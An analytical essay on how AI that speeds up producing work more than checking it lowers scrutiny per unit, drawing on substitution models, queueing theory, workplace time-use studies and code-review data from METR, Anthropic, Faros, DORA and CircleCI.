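The team values both output and scrutiny. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily it accepts more of one in place of the other. If σ is 0, the team insists on a fixed amount of scrutiny for every unit of output. If σ is large, it easily gives up scrutiny for more output.

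When the team has divided its day in the best way, it can't gain by moving an hour between producing and reviewing. An hour of producing yields *a* units of output and an hour of reviewing yields *b* units of scrutiny, so *a* units of output must be worth the same to the team as *b* units of scrutiny. One extra unit of scrutiny is then worth *a/b* units of output.

The less scrutiny each unit already gets, the more the team will give up for a little extra. When σ is constant, this takes the form

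worth of a unit of scrutiny = c × (S/Q)^(−1/σ)

where *c* reflects how much the team cares about checking. Setting this equal to a/b and solving for S/Q gives

S/Q = c^σ × (a/b)^(−σ)

To get the hours, replace S/Q with (b × t_r) ÷ (a × t_p) and rearrange:

t_p/t_r = c^(−σ) × (a/b)^(σ−1)

The term with *c* is the same before and after AI, so it drops out of any comparison. How the day is divided depends only on the relative speed a/b.

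A hypothetical team spends six hours a day producing six units and two hours checking them, or 20 minutes per unit. AI then makes producing four times faster but doesn't change the speed of checking, so a/b is 4.

| Case | Producing (hours) | Checking (hours) | Units a day | Checking per unit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20 |
| σ = 0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 13.7 | 20 |
| σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 19.2 | 10 |
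| σ = 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.0 | 5 |
| σ = 2 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 29.5 | 1.25 |

At σ = 1, the team divides its time as before, and scrutiny per unit falls to a quarter. At σ = 0.5, the team spends 60% more time checking, but each unit still gets half the scrutiny it used to. At σ = 2, the team almost stops checking. Scrutiny per unit stays the same only at σ = 0, and even then output more than doubles.

So as long as σ is above 0, speeding up production more than checking reduces scrutiny per unit, even without greed, haste or competition. An hour of checking now takes the place of four units of output instead of one, and a team that responds to that tradeoff at all will check each unit less.

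If AI makes both activities four times faster, a/b stays at 1. The team still spends six hours producing and two hours checking, but it now produces 24 units and checks each for five minutes, which accomplishes as much as 20 minutes did before. Scrutiny per unit is unchanged for any value of σ.

Scrutiny per unit rises only if checking speeds up more than producing does. If checking becomes eight times faster and producing four times faster, scrutiny per unit doubles when σ = 1. When σ = 0.5, it rises by 41%, even though the team cuts its reviewing time from 2 hours to about 1.5.

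The value of σ depends on the work. It should be low where an unchecked item is nearly worthless, as with a drug dose or a bridge design. It should be higher for rough sketches or advertising images, where people can make fifty, glance at them and throw most away. In safety research, σ could be high when researchers are looking for promising leads and can tolerate many poor experiments, but low when they can't because the results will decide whether a model is safe to release.

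The formulas also assume that a team able to do more of everything wants the same mix as before. Households did not keep the same mix when they started to wash their sheets more often. If the team runs out of experiments worth doing, it may spend the remaining hours on checking, and scrutiny per unit could then rise even though production had sped up more than checking. The formulas assume a fixed working day too, but the team could go home early or the company could employ fewer people.

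### Tasks that are worth doing only because they are cheap

METR has applied similar economics to a different problem, which is how to measure what AI adds to someone's productivity. Its starting point is task substitution: people move their time towards tasks that AI has made cheap, including some that were not worth doing before. METR's note on the subject, published in May 2026, defines three measures of "uplift", or productivity gain:

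- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster a person could get through her pre-AI workday with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer her current workday would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how much more her work is now worth.

In METR's example, a software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (proposed code changes). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she completes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

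Her old workday would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new workday would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value is between these two figures. METR suggests measuring value by the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which gives a gain of about 41%.

The engineer's hours do not change because that square-root formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, as in the case of the team that kept its six and two hours. If we replace documents with checking in METR's example, the engineer produces twice as many pull requests with the same total amount of checking, so each pull request gets half as much.

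The same arithmetic shows how the team at σ = 1 could think it is doing well even though its scrutiny per unit has fallen by three quarters. Its old workday would now take 3.5 hours, an uplift of 129%, and its new workday would have taken 26 hours without AI, an uplift of 225%. By the team's own valuation, its work is worth 183% more.

The three measures differ more as the speedup grows. If a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one now, METR's figures are 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the value figure always lies between the other two when people divide their time optimally and doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value.

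The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two authors began building apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had not saved enough time to make this worthwhile. The work now took minutes instead of months, which felt like an enormous gain, but he had never bothered to do it before, so the apps were probably not worth much to him.

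Suppose an app would have taken 200 hours to write, now takes one, and is worth three hours of its maker's time. The maker would not have written it before, so the gain is two hours (the app's value minus the hour spent writing it) rather than the 199 hours saved. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of technical workers.

METR makes a related criticism of an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. But each task, such as "prepare reports and memos", covers a group of smaller jobs. People may use Claude mainly for the jobs it speeds up most, including new ones, and still spend as much time on the whole task as before. An 80% saving on each request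 could then free very little time for anything else, including checking.

Cadillac tasks also create more work that might need checking. Nobody has to review an app that only its author uses. But if the same person uses AI to add a convenient feature to a codebase that hundreds of people depend on, a reviewer has to spend time on a change that nobody thought worth making a year earlier.

### When the harm falls on someone else

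In both models, a team can be right to reduce scrutiny if it gets much more output in return and judges itself better off. This is good for everyone else only if the team knows what scrutiny is worth and counts its full value when deciding.

METR notes that people divide their time according to how much they believe AI speeds up each task, and that this belief may be mistaken. Suppose the team at σ = 1 has a reviewing assistant and thinks it makes checking four times faster. The team keeps its two hours of review and believes five minutes is enough to check each of its 24 units to the old standard. If the assistant adds nothing, each unit gets a quarter of the old scrutiny, and the timesheet won't reveal the mistake.

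Harm can also grow much faster than output. Suppose one unit in ten has a serious fault, and 20 minutes of checking per unit catches 80% of these faults, with each minute catching the same share of those that remain. Before AI, the team lets through 0.12 faults a day, or about one every eight working days. At σ = 1, it makes four times as many units with AI but checks each for five minutes, which catches only a third of the faults. About 1.6 faults now get through each day, 13 times as many as before.

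Even the team that keeps checking each unit for 20 minutes lets through more than twice as many faults as before, because it makes more than twice as many units. To hold faults at one every eight days, it would have to check each unit for about 28 minutes. It could then produce about 11 units a day, still nearly double its old output. When the total number of failures matters, as it does for dangerous ones, each item needs more checking as output grows.

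A team that suffered the consequences of every fault would take this into account, but the harm often falls on other people. Newport points out that more efficient steam engines covered buildings in soot, and that email, by making messages easy to send, led to a working day in which the average office worker is interrupted every two minutes. Email saves the sender time by taking up the recipients' time. Inside a company, a researcher who is promoted for the number of experiments she runs may be little affected when one turns out to be wrong.

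Faster production makes this problem worse even if each fault does the same amount of harm. Suppose the last hour of checking each day prevents harm worth 20 units of output, with 2 falling on the company and 18 on its customers or the public. Before AI, the company could have produced one unit in that hour, so it checks, because checking saves it 2 units. Once AI lets it produce four units in the hour, checking still saves it only 2, so it stops. Society as a whole then gains 4 units of output but suffers harm worth 20. If the company had to pay for all of the harm, it would keep checking.

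## Where has the time saved by AI at work gone?

An ideal study of where saved time goes would measure people's total hours, how much work they finish and how long they spend checking it, before and after they start using AI. The main studies of office work each cover only part of this, and most rely on people's own estimates of the time they save, which can be badly wrong.

### How much time is there to spend?

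A trial by METR in early 2025 is the best-known evidence that such estimates can be wrong. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed it had saved them time, an error of about 40 percentage points. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to AI's effect now. But the trial showed that people can sincerely report time savings that didn't happen.

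METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the largest savings.

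METR also had trouble timing the work because developers using AI agents often worked on an unrelated task while they waited. This is a small piece of evidence that some of the time saved goes into doing more work.

The savings are also very unequal. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. Of those with jobs, 55% did not use AI for work regularly, and 33% used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% reported saving eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. A study of typical office workers therefore mostly covers people who save little time. Engineers at AI companies are more likely to be among the 9%.

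### Have working hours fallen?

Payroll records provide a check on people's memories. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Danish records to surveys of workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting, law and teaching. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how hours and earnings had changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users since ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

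A study in Denmark found that chatbots had no effect on users' recorded hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in the country's standard 37-hour week. The same was true of people who used chatbots daily and of those who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also didn't hire or dismiss people at a different rate, so employers don't seem to have turned the saved time into job cuts.

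Workers could still have gained a little free time without the data showing it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that people who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8% less because of it, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of users reported almost no change, some reported working over 20% less, and a few said they worked longer. If Danish users saved 3.8% of their time and took half of it off, their hours would fall by 1.9%, which is just small enough that Humlum and Vestergaard could not rule it out. Payroll records also probably don't show when salaried employees leave early on Friday or answer messages at night.

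*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, measured time using the software's activity logs instead of asking workers to estimate it.

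| Hours per week | Before the trial | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Working time in blocks free of email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Writing in Word (regular Word users) | 1.6 | no clear change | no clear change |

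The third column is for people who, because they had received Copilot, used it in at least half of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues calculated its figures by attributing the whole average effect to these regular users. If occasional users saved some time too, the figure of 3.6 hours is too high. The middle column doesn't depend on this assumption.

Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, but spent less time on them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the experiment, also found no sign that people saved time by neglecting their inboxes.

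The drop in evening and weekend email, which accounts for almost a quarter of the time saved on email, comes closest to showing a shorter working week. But the logs covered only Microsoft's programs, so a worker who stopped answering email at 9 p.m. may have stopped working or switched to another company's program. The extra hours in blocks free of email don't show how people used the time either, since Dillon and colleagues counted any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. People could have spent those hours on new projects, on careful checking or not working at all.

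Workplaces also had little opportunity to absorb the saved time, because the experiment lasted only six months and the typical participant had just one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found that people changed habits they could change alone, such as how they handled email, but not those that required agreement from others, such as how long meetings lasted. A manager is unlikely to raise a team's targets because one member gets through her inbox faster. The later effect may therefore differ from the one seen during the experiment.

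Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about hours in *AI and the Extended Workday*. They used diaries in which about 124,000 Americans each recorded everything they had done on one day between 2004 and 2023. They estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours in weekly work. Leisure fell, especially time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling.

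Diaries record work done at home better than payroll records do, which might explain part of the difference from Denmark. But Jiang and colleagues measured whether AI could affect an occupation, and had no record of whether the diarists used it. An increase of 3.75 hours a week is also surprisingly large for a period that ended in 2023. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which only 24% of American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024. If 40% of people in highly exposed occupations had used it a year earlier, and nobody in the less exposed ones, each user would have had to work more than nine extra hours a week to raise the average by that much.

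The effect could have reached people who didn't use AI, for instance if employers expected more of everyone. Jiang and colleagues also propose that AI makes it easier to monitor staff, and they found larger increases where workers had little bargaining power. These factors could plausibly lengthen hours without anyone reinvesting saved time. In 2023, office work was also still settling after the pandemic, and jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home.

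Companies that sell monitoring software have also found longer workdays among AI users. In October 2026, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* compared the two groups using the company's own records. The comparison can't show whether the AI use or the longer days came first, because people with too much to do have a good reason to try AI.

The evidence on total hours is mixed, but the Danish study best combines a large sample, known AI users and independent records. It gives little support to the idea that people had taken most of their saved time as leisure, at least by the end of 2024.

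### More work, or the same work sooner?

When Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish chatbot users what they did with the time they saved, 85% said they moved it to other tasks at work. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks that AI had made faster, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

The "other tasks" in these answers include work that people already had to do, so the answers don't show that nearly all the saved time went into extra work. Someone who uses an hour saved on Tuesday to do Wednesday's work is part of the 85%, even if she takes on nothing new. Only 12% of users at workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training said AI had given them additional work. About 5% did more of the same tasks and 8% had entirely new ones. The share with new tasks was about 17% where employers actively promoted chatbots.

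An American poll that asked a narrower question also produced a lower figure. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a survey of 1,068 full-time workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 26% of AI users put saved time into additional tasks, while 46% said they were expected to handle more after they started using AI. The second figure suggests some of the pressure to do more comes from employers, although Hubstaff has a commercial interest in the subject.

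Governments have tended to describe the same shift more favourably. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency evaluated a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which 56 government bodies shared about 5,765 licences, according to the agency's appendix. About 40% of the 831 people who answered the final survey said Copilot had let them move time to higher-value work, such as mentoring, strategic planning, contact with the public and other stakeholders, and improving their products. A British department reported something similar after its own trial. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* gives an estimated saving of 19 minutes a day, which staff often used for project delivery and planning.

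Neither result is much evidence of whether the scope of people's jobs has grown. A civil servant who spends longer advising a new colleague may be doing her existing job better, while one who uses the time to launch another programme has widened it. The Australian evaluators relied on participants' own judgements and had no comparison group. Employees would also find it awkward to tell their employer that a new tool had helped them spend more time on unimportant work.

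### People who use AI heavily

The evidence for wider scope is more direct in technology companies. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. For almost every kind of task, they reported spending slightly less time than they would without Claude but producing much more.

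A person who is 50% more productive could finish her old work in two-thirds of the time. If she spends only 5% less time on her work, about 85% of the time she could have saved goes into extra output. The 5% is an illustration, because Anthropic asked people to rate the change on a scale and did not count hours. But whenever time falls slightly and output rises a lot, most of the potential saving has gone into extra output.

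The staff also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Together with the 59%, this suggests that about a sixth of everything they did was new. It included interactive dashboards, fixes for small annoyances and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. One researcher thought of Claude as a million horses, rather than the faster car other people imagined, because many copies could try different ideas at once. The team that does the first stage of Claude's training used Claude's coding tool mainly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

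Some of the new work may have improved scrutiny. Staff mentioned tests and documentation among the useful but tedious jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and one said Claude helped them test more thoroughly. Anthropic did not report how much of the 27% was this kind of work. The figure is good evidence of task substitution, but it combines extra tests with extra experiments.

Some respondents spent much longer on tasks with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or understand something they hadn't written. Anthropic says it isn't clear how those who did save time used it. The survey could not distinguish between more engineering, other kinds of work, reviewing Claude's output and time away from the office.

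Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* probably drew enthusiastic answers. The respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and the first item on the survey asked for their name. About half volunteered after seeing a message on the company's internal channels, and the rest replied when Anthropic contacted them directly (31% of those contacted did). They were also using models far weaker than today's.

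Fieldwork can reveal changes that a questionnaire misses. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. Ye regularly watched people work and attended their meetings, and the researchers held more than 40 interviews. According to heise online's *Study: AI does not make work easier, but more intense*, the fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, and the company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

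In an interview with Counts, a writer at the university's business school, Ye described three changes. People took on work that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several tasks at once, for example by running AI agents in the background while they reviewed code. People often described each burst of work as exciting, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back over a longer period.

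Ye saw these things herself or heard about them from employees. She also argues that AI raises people's output, which raises expectations and pushes them to take on more, until tiredness and constant switching lead to mistakes. She may well be right, but the researchers studied a single company and had no similar group without AI. A growing business, ambitious colleagues or fear of losing a job could also lead people to work in the evening. Ye presented the increase in errors as a risk and gave no count of them.

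Her account does show how saved time could be absorbed without managers ordering it. It also shows how a timesheet could overstate checking. An engineer who spends an hour reviewing code while monitoring three AI agents would record an hour of review, but may have done much less than an hour's worth of checking.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times faster. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable the work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

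Suppose someone answers 3 and 2, meaning she thinks this week's work would have taken three weeks without AI but is worth only two weeks of her old work. One explanation is task substitution. Another is that the tenth experiment on a question is worth less than the first, even if she chose it sensibly. In both cases she has done more work, so the gap is consistent with absorption. But METR's headline questions did not ask about changes in working hours, so her answers don't show how much of the saved time she spent working.

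METR doubts the size of the gains. Its staff, who know how far developers misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

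### Did people spend the time checking?

In general office work, there is fairly strong evidence that people spend most of their saved time on the job. The evidence on whether they take on new work is much weaker, because few researchers separated new work from existing duties done sooner or better. The studies that show a clear increase in scope are of technical workers, who save more time than most people and usually have a long list of things they would like to build. These studies are therefore a better guide to AI laboratories than the Danish average, but they have the weakest samples and no control groups.

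The larger gap concerns checking. Nobody can calculate absorption without measuring checking, which almost none of these studies did:

| Evidence | Working hours | Amount of work | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish surveys and payroll | Official records | Workers' answers | Only as a new task |
| Copilot experiment at 66 firms | Time in Microsoft programs | Emails and documents | Not measured |
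| American time diaries | One-day diaries | Not measured | Not measured |
| Australian Copilot trial | Estimated savings per task | Not measured | Comments on verifying AI output |
| Survey of Anthropic staff | Ratings for each kind of task | Ratings for each kind of task | Mentioned in interviews |
| Berkeley fieldwork | Observation and interviews | Observation and interviews | Not measured separately |
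| METR's survey | Share of time by activity | Estimates of speed and value | Asked about, but not yet analysed |

Among the broad studies, Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey comes closest to measuring how much saved time goes into checking AI. Of the new AI-related tasks workers described, 35% involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 42% involved generating content. These are shares of new tasks, not of saved time, and only 8–17% of users had any new tasks. If those tasks were spread evenly, roughly 3–6% of users had taken on new checking work.

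Much of that work existed only because of AI. Many teachers had to check whether students had written their homework with a chatbot, and one in ten teachers who had never used AI at work still reported new duties because of it. This adds to reviewing hours, but the homework itself may get no more scrutiny than before, because the teacher now has to establish who wrote it first.

In the Australian trial, many participants searched Copilot's output for invented facts, and some reread entire documents, which used up much of the time they had saved. For some tasks, up to 7% said Copilot made the work slower overall, partly because of the checking. In the Digital Transformation Agency's survey during the trial, 61% of managers could not confidently recognise work produced by Copilot, so they would have struggled to give it extra attention.

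Frank Nagle and his co-authors did have records of both producing and reviewing. The records came from GitHub, a platform where programmers share and develop software, which logs when someone writes code, reviews another person's contribution or deals with a reported problem. In 2022 GitHub launched GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the office product, and gave it free to developers on highly ranked open-source projects. The researchers used the records to study its effect on developers' work, according to MIT Sloan. Their 2025 working paper, as Scientific American summarises it, indicates that AI can lead developers to spend less of their time on project management, including code review, and more on writing code.

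In the model of a team that divides its day between producing and checking, this shift would imply an elasticity of substitution above 1, meaning these developers gave up review fairly easily for more code. The category also includes work such as keeping lists of problems to fix, so review itself may have fallen less than the total. Open-source developers can largely choose what to work on, and many prefer writing code to reading other people's. If a company instead requires someone to review every change before accepting it, the extra code ends up in a queue.

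## What happens when more AI-made work reaches the same reviewers?

How long a change waits in that queue depends on two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of changes that reach the reviewers each day. The review rate, μ, is the number they could finish each day if they never ran out of work. If λ is larger than μ, the backlog keeps growing. A team that receives 12 changes a day and can review 10 will have about 100 unreviewed changes after ten working weeks.

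Waits become long well before that point. If changes arrive at random moments and some take much longer to review than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives

average time from arrival to end of review = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Suppose the team can review 10 changes a day. When 8 arrive each day, a change takes half a day on average to get through. When 19% more arrive, or 9.5 a day, the average rises to two days, which is four times as long.

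| Arrivals a day | Reviewers' load | Average time (days) | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |

Times rise this steeply because reviewers can't save unused time from quiet periods for busy ones. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day, and four extra changes arrive on a Monday. If 8 changes normally arrive each day, the team can review two extra changes a day and clears the backlog in about two days. If 9.5 normally arrive, it can review only half an extra change a day and needs eight days, by which time another busy Monday has come. If changes arrive in bursts, such as before a deadline, waits are longer than the formula suggests.

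If AI doubled both rates, to 16 arrivals and 20 reviews a day, the average time would fall to a quarter of a day. The queue becomes a problem only when AI speeds up production more than review.

### When mistakes come back

Reviewers miss some errors, and the faulty changes come back later for repair and another review. Suppose the same team receives 8 new changes a day and one in ten approved changes comes back. The team then has about 8.9 changes to review each day (8 ÷ 0.9), and each pass through the queue takes 0.9 days instead of half a day. If one in five comes back, the team has 10 to review each day (8 ÷ 0.8), even though it still receives only 8 new ones. That is its full capacity, so the queue never settles at a stable length.

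Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, built a fuller model of this. In it, AI drafts a piece of work at almost no human cost, a person reviews the draft, and any error she misses takes up more of the team's time later:

average human time per item = review time + (chance of a missed error × repair time)

In the main illustration, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on the draft and misses an error in 15% of drafts. Including repairs, a task done with AI averages 0.85 hours, a saving of 15%. This implies that each missed error takes about 2.3 hours to repair.

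But the average wait also depends on how much task times vary. For a single reviewer, the wait before she starts on an item is

average wait = λ × (average of the squared task times) ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × average task time))

The formula squares the time each task takes, so a three-hour repair counts 36 times as much as a half-hour review. Everything behind the repair in the queue has to wait. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes when people do the work by hand and 42 minutes when they use AI, even though AI saves time on the average task. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the time saved matters more than the variation in task times, and AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three.

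Bartolucci and Vivo emphasise the case where AI lengthens the wait. But with these numbers, if one task arrives every two hours, each takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI, because the time AI saves on the task almost makes up for the longer wait.

Under their condition, AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing a draft and repairing its missed errors takes less human time than doing the task by hand. If each repair took six hours instead of 2.3, the average human time per task would be 1.4 hours, and the tool would add to the backlog even if drafting took no human time. A team can easily overlook this added work if the repairs fall to another department or to the team's customers.

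### Why busy reviewers check less

In the model so far, the reviewer spends the same time on every draft. In practice she can glance at a draft, judge how risky it looks and decide how closely to read it. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how closely a sensible reviewer would read. Let π be her estimate of the chance that the draft contains an error, K the harm if the error gets through, and κ the rate at which checking removes the risk. Each hour she spends also delays everything else in the queue, and θ is the harm from that delay.

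The first minutes of checking prevent harm at a rate of κ × π × K per hour. Checking is worthwhile only if this is more than θ, so she reads the draft only if

π > θ ÷ (κ × K)

A longer queue raises θ because more work is waiting behind each draft, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts through unread. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common, and the resulting congestion raises her threshold for passing a draft unread from an 11% chance of error to 33%. By the same formulas, the time she spends checking a draft with a 50% chance of error falls from 46 minutes to 13.

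These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has yet fitted the model to a real team. In the model, scrutiny can fall because of congestion alone, even if reviewers are not lazy and don't trust AI too much. If much of the harm falls on outsiders and the reviewer doesn't count it, K is smaller and she lets through even more. Bartolucci and Vivo note that when the threshold is predictable, anyone who wants to get something past the reviewer can make it look like the work she usually skips. Randomly checking some low-risk items would make this harder.

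A team can add reviewers, but it usually needs the senior engineers who know the system best, and they are hard to hire quickly. Without more reviewers, it must let work wait longer, check each item less closely, or accept fewer items.

### Anthropic's AI reviewers

Code output per engineer at Anthropic tripled over the year to March 2026, and reviewers came to skim many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes the system Anthropic built in response, which now examines nearly every pull request at the company. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, try to weed out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. Larger changes get more agents. The agents can't approve a change, so a person still makes that decision.

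A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25. The same money would buy 9 to 15 minutes of work from an engineer who costs her employer $100 an hour.

The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the system arrived to 54% afterwards. The agents found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines.

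More comments don't necessarily mean more scrutiny. If AI-written code contains more bugs, comments will increase even if nobody reads more carefully. A person who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, so the 16% is not the share of changes that people had reviewed properly. The 54% also combines comments from people and agents, and human reviewers may be writing fewer than before because they expect the agents to catch the bugs.

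There is better evidence that the agents find things people would miss. In one case, a one-line change that would normally have been approved quickly turned out to break the login system of a live service, and the engineer who wrote it said they would not have noticed. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they can ignore a trivial comment without marking it as wrong, and the figure doesn't include bugs the agents missed.

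Automated review has therefore expanded to cover almost 100% of changes, but people probably scrutinize each one less. If the number of pull requests tripled along with the code and people spent the same total hours reviewing, each change got a third of the human attention it used to. People also have to read the agents' findings. Anthropic could test whether total scrutiny rose by planting known bugs in a sample of changes and comparing how many reach the live product with and without the agents.

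### Longer waits and unread code

The widest data on what happens at other companies come from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which developers used AI least with the two in which they used it most:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
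|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Comments per pull request | +25% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

Most of the extra load shows up as waiting. Review time rose fivefold, but it can include days when nobody looks at the change, so the rise isn't evidence of closer reading. Comments per pull request increased, but the length of pull requests increased more, so comments per line fell by about a sixth. Even that lower rate may overstate how much reviewing people did, since AI agents reviewed a quarter of the pull requests and tend to write long comments.

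The 31% figure is the relative increase in unreviewed merges, not the share of changes that skip review. Suppose 10% of merges skipped review before. If the number of unreviewed merges rose by 31%, their share rose only to about 11.3%, because total merges also went up. If the share itself rose by 31%, it is now 13.1%. In both cases a smaller share of changes is reviewed than before, but the drop is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

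The incident figures are inconsistent. If monthly incidents rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet merges per developer went up. The measures probably come from different groups of companies, or from averages dominated by a few extreme teams, so I would not rely on the claim that incidents per change have more than tripled.

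Faros also had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in these teams over the two years could be part of the result. Second-hand accounts have also introduced errors. Faros found that the defect rate per developer increased by 9% in its 2025 sample and by 54% in its 2026 sample, but *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) says the rate rose "from 9% to 54%".

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. For its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers that summer. Those who used AI more reported that their teams delivered changes faster, but also that more releases failed or needed unplanned fixes. A year earlier, DORA had also linked AI use to more failures, but with slightly slower delivery.

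The same heavy users also rated their code quality higher. Both answers could be right, because code can look good to the person writing it and still break something when it runs with the rest of the system. A follow-up, DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), calls the extra checking a "verification tax" and predicts that it will be heaviest soon after a company adopts AI.

The two organisations disagree about whether good engineering habits help. DORA concluded that AI magnifies a company's existing strengths and weaknesses, while Faros found the same deterioration in well-run teams as in others. DORA relies on what people say about their work, and Faros on logs without a control group, so neither's evidence settles the disagreement. They agree that failures rise with AI use, but neither measured how long people spend reading code.

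More recent figures suggest that code has begun to fail less often while unfinished work accumulates. CircleCI, which sells software that tests code changes automatically, analysed more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. Developers usually work on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and merge it into the main version when it is ready. According to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, activity on feature branches had grown by 40% since the first quarter, but activity on the main version by only 17%. Tests on the main version were passing more often after a five-year low, and developers were fixing failures sooner.

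The newsletter explains the cost of the pile-up with Little's law:

average time to finish = average number of items in progress ÷ items finished per week

A team that finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress takes an average of two weeks to finish each one. If AI lets it work on 40 at once and it still finishes 10 a week, each takes four weeks. Some of the unfinished branches may be experiments that nobody meant to merge, which would take no reviewer time. But Lines also reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that AI-assisted pull requests are less than half as likely to get merged, so reviewers are either rejecting many of them or never getting to them.

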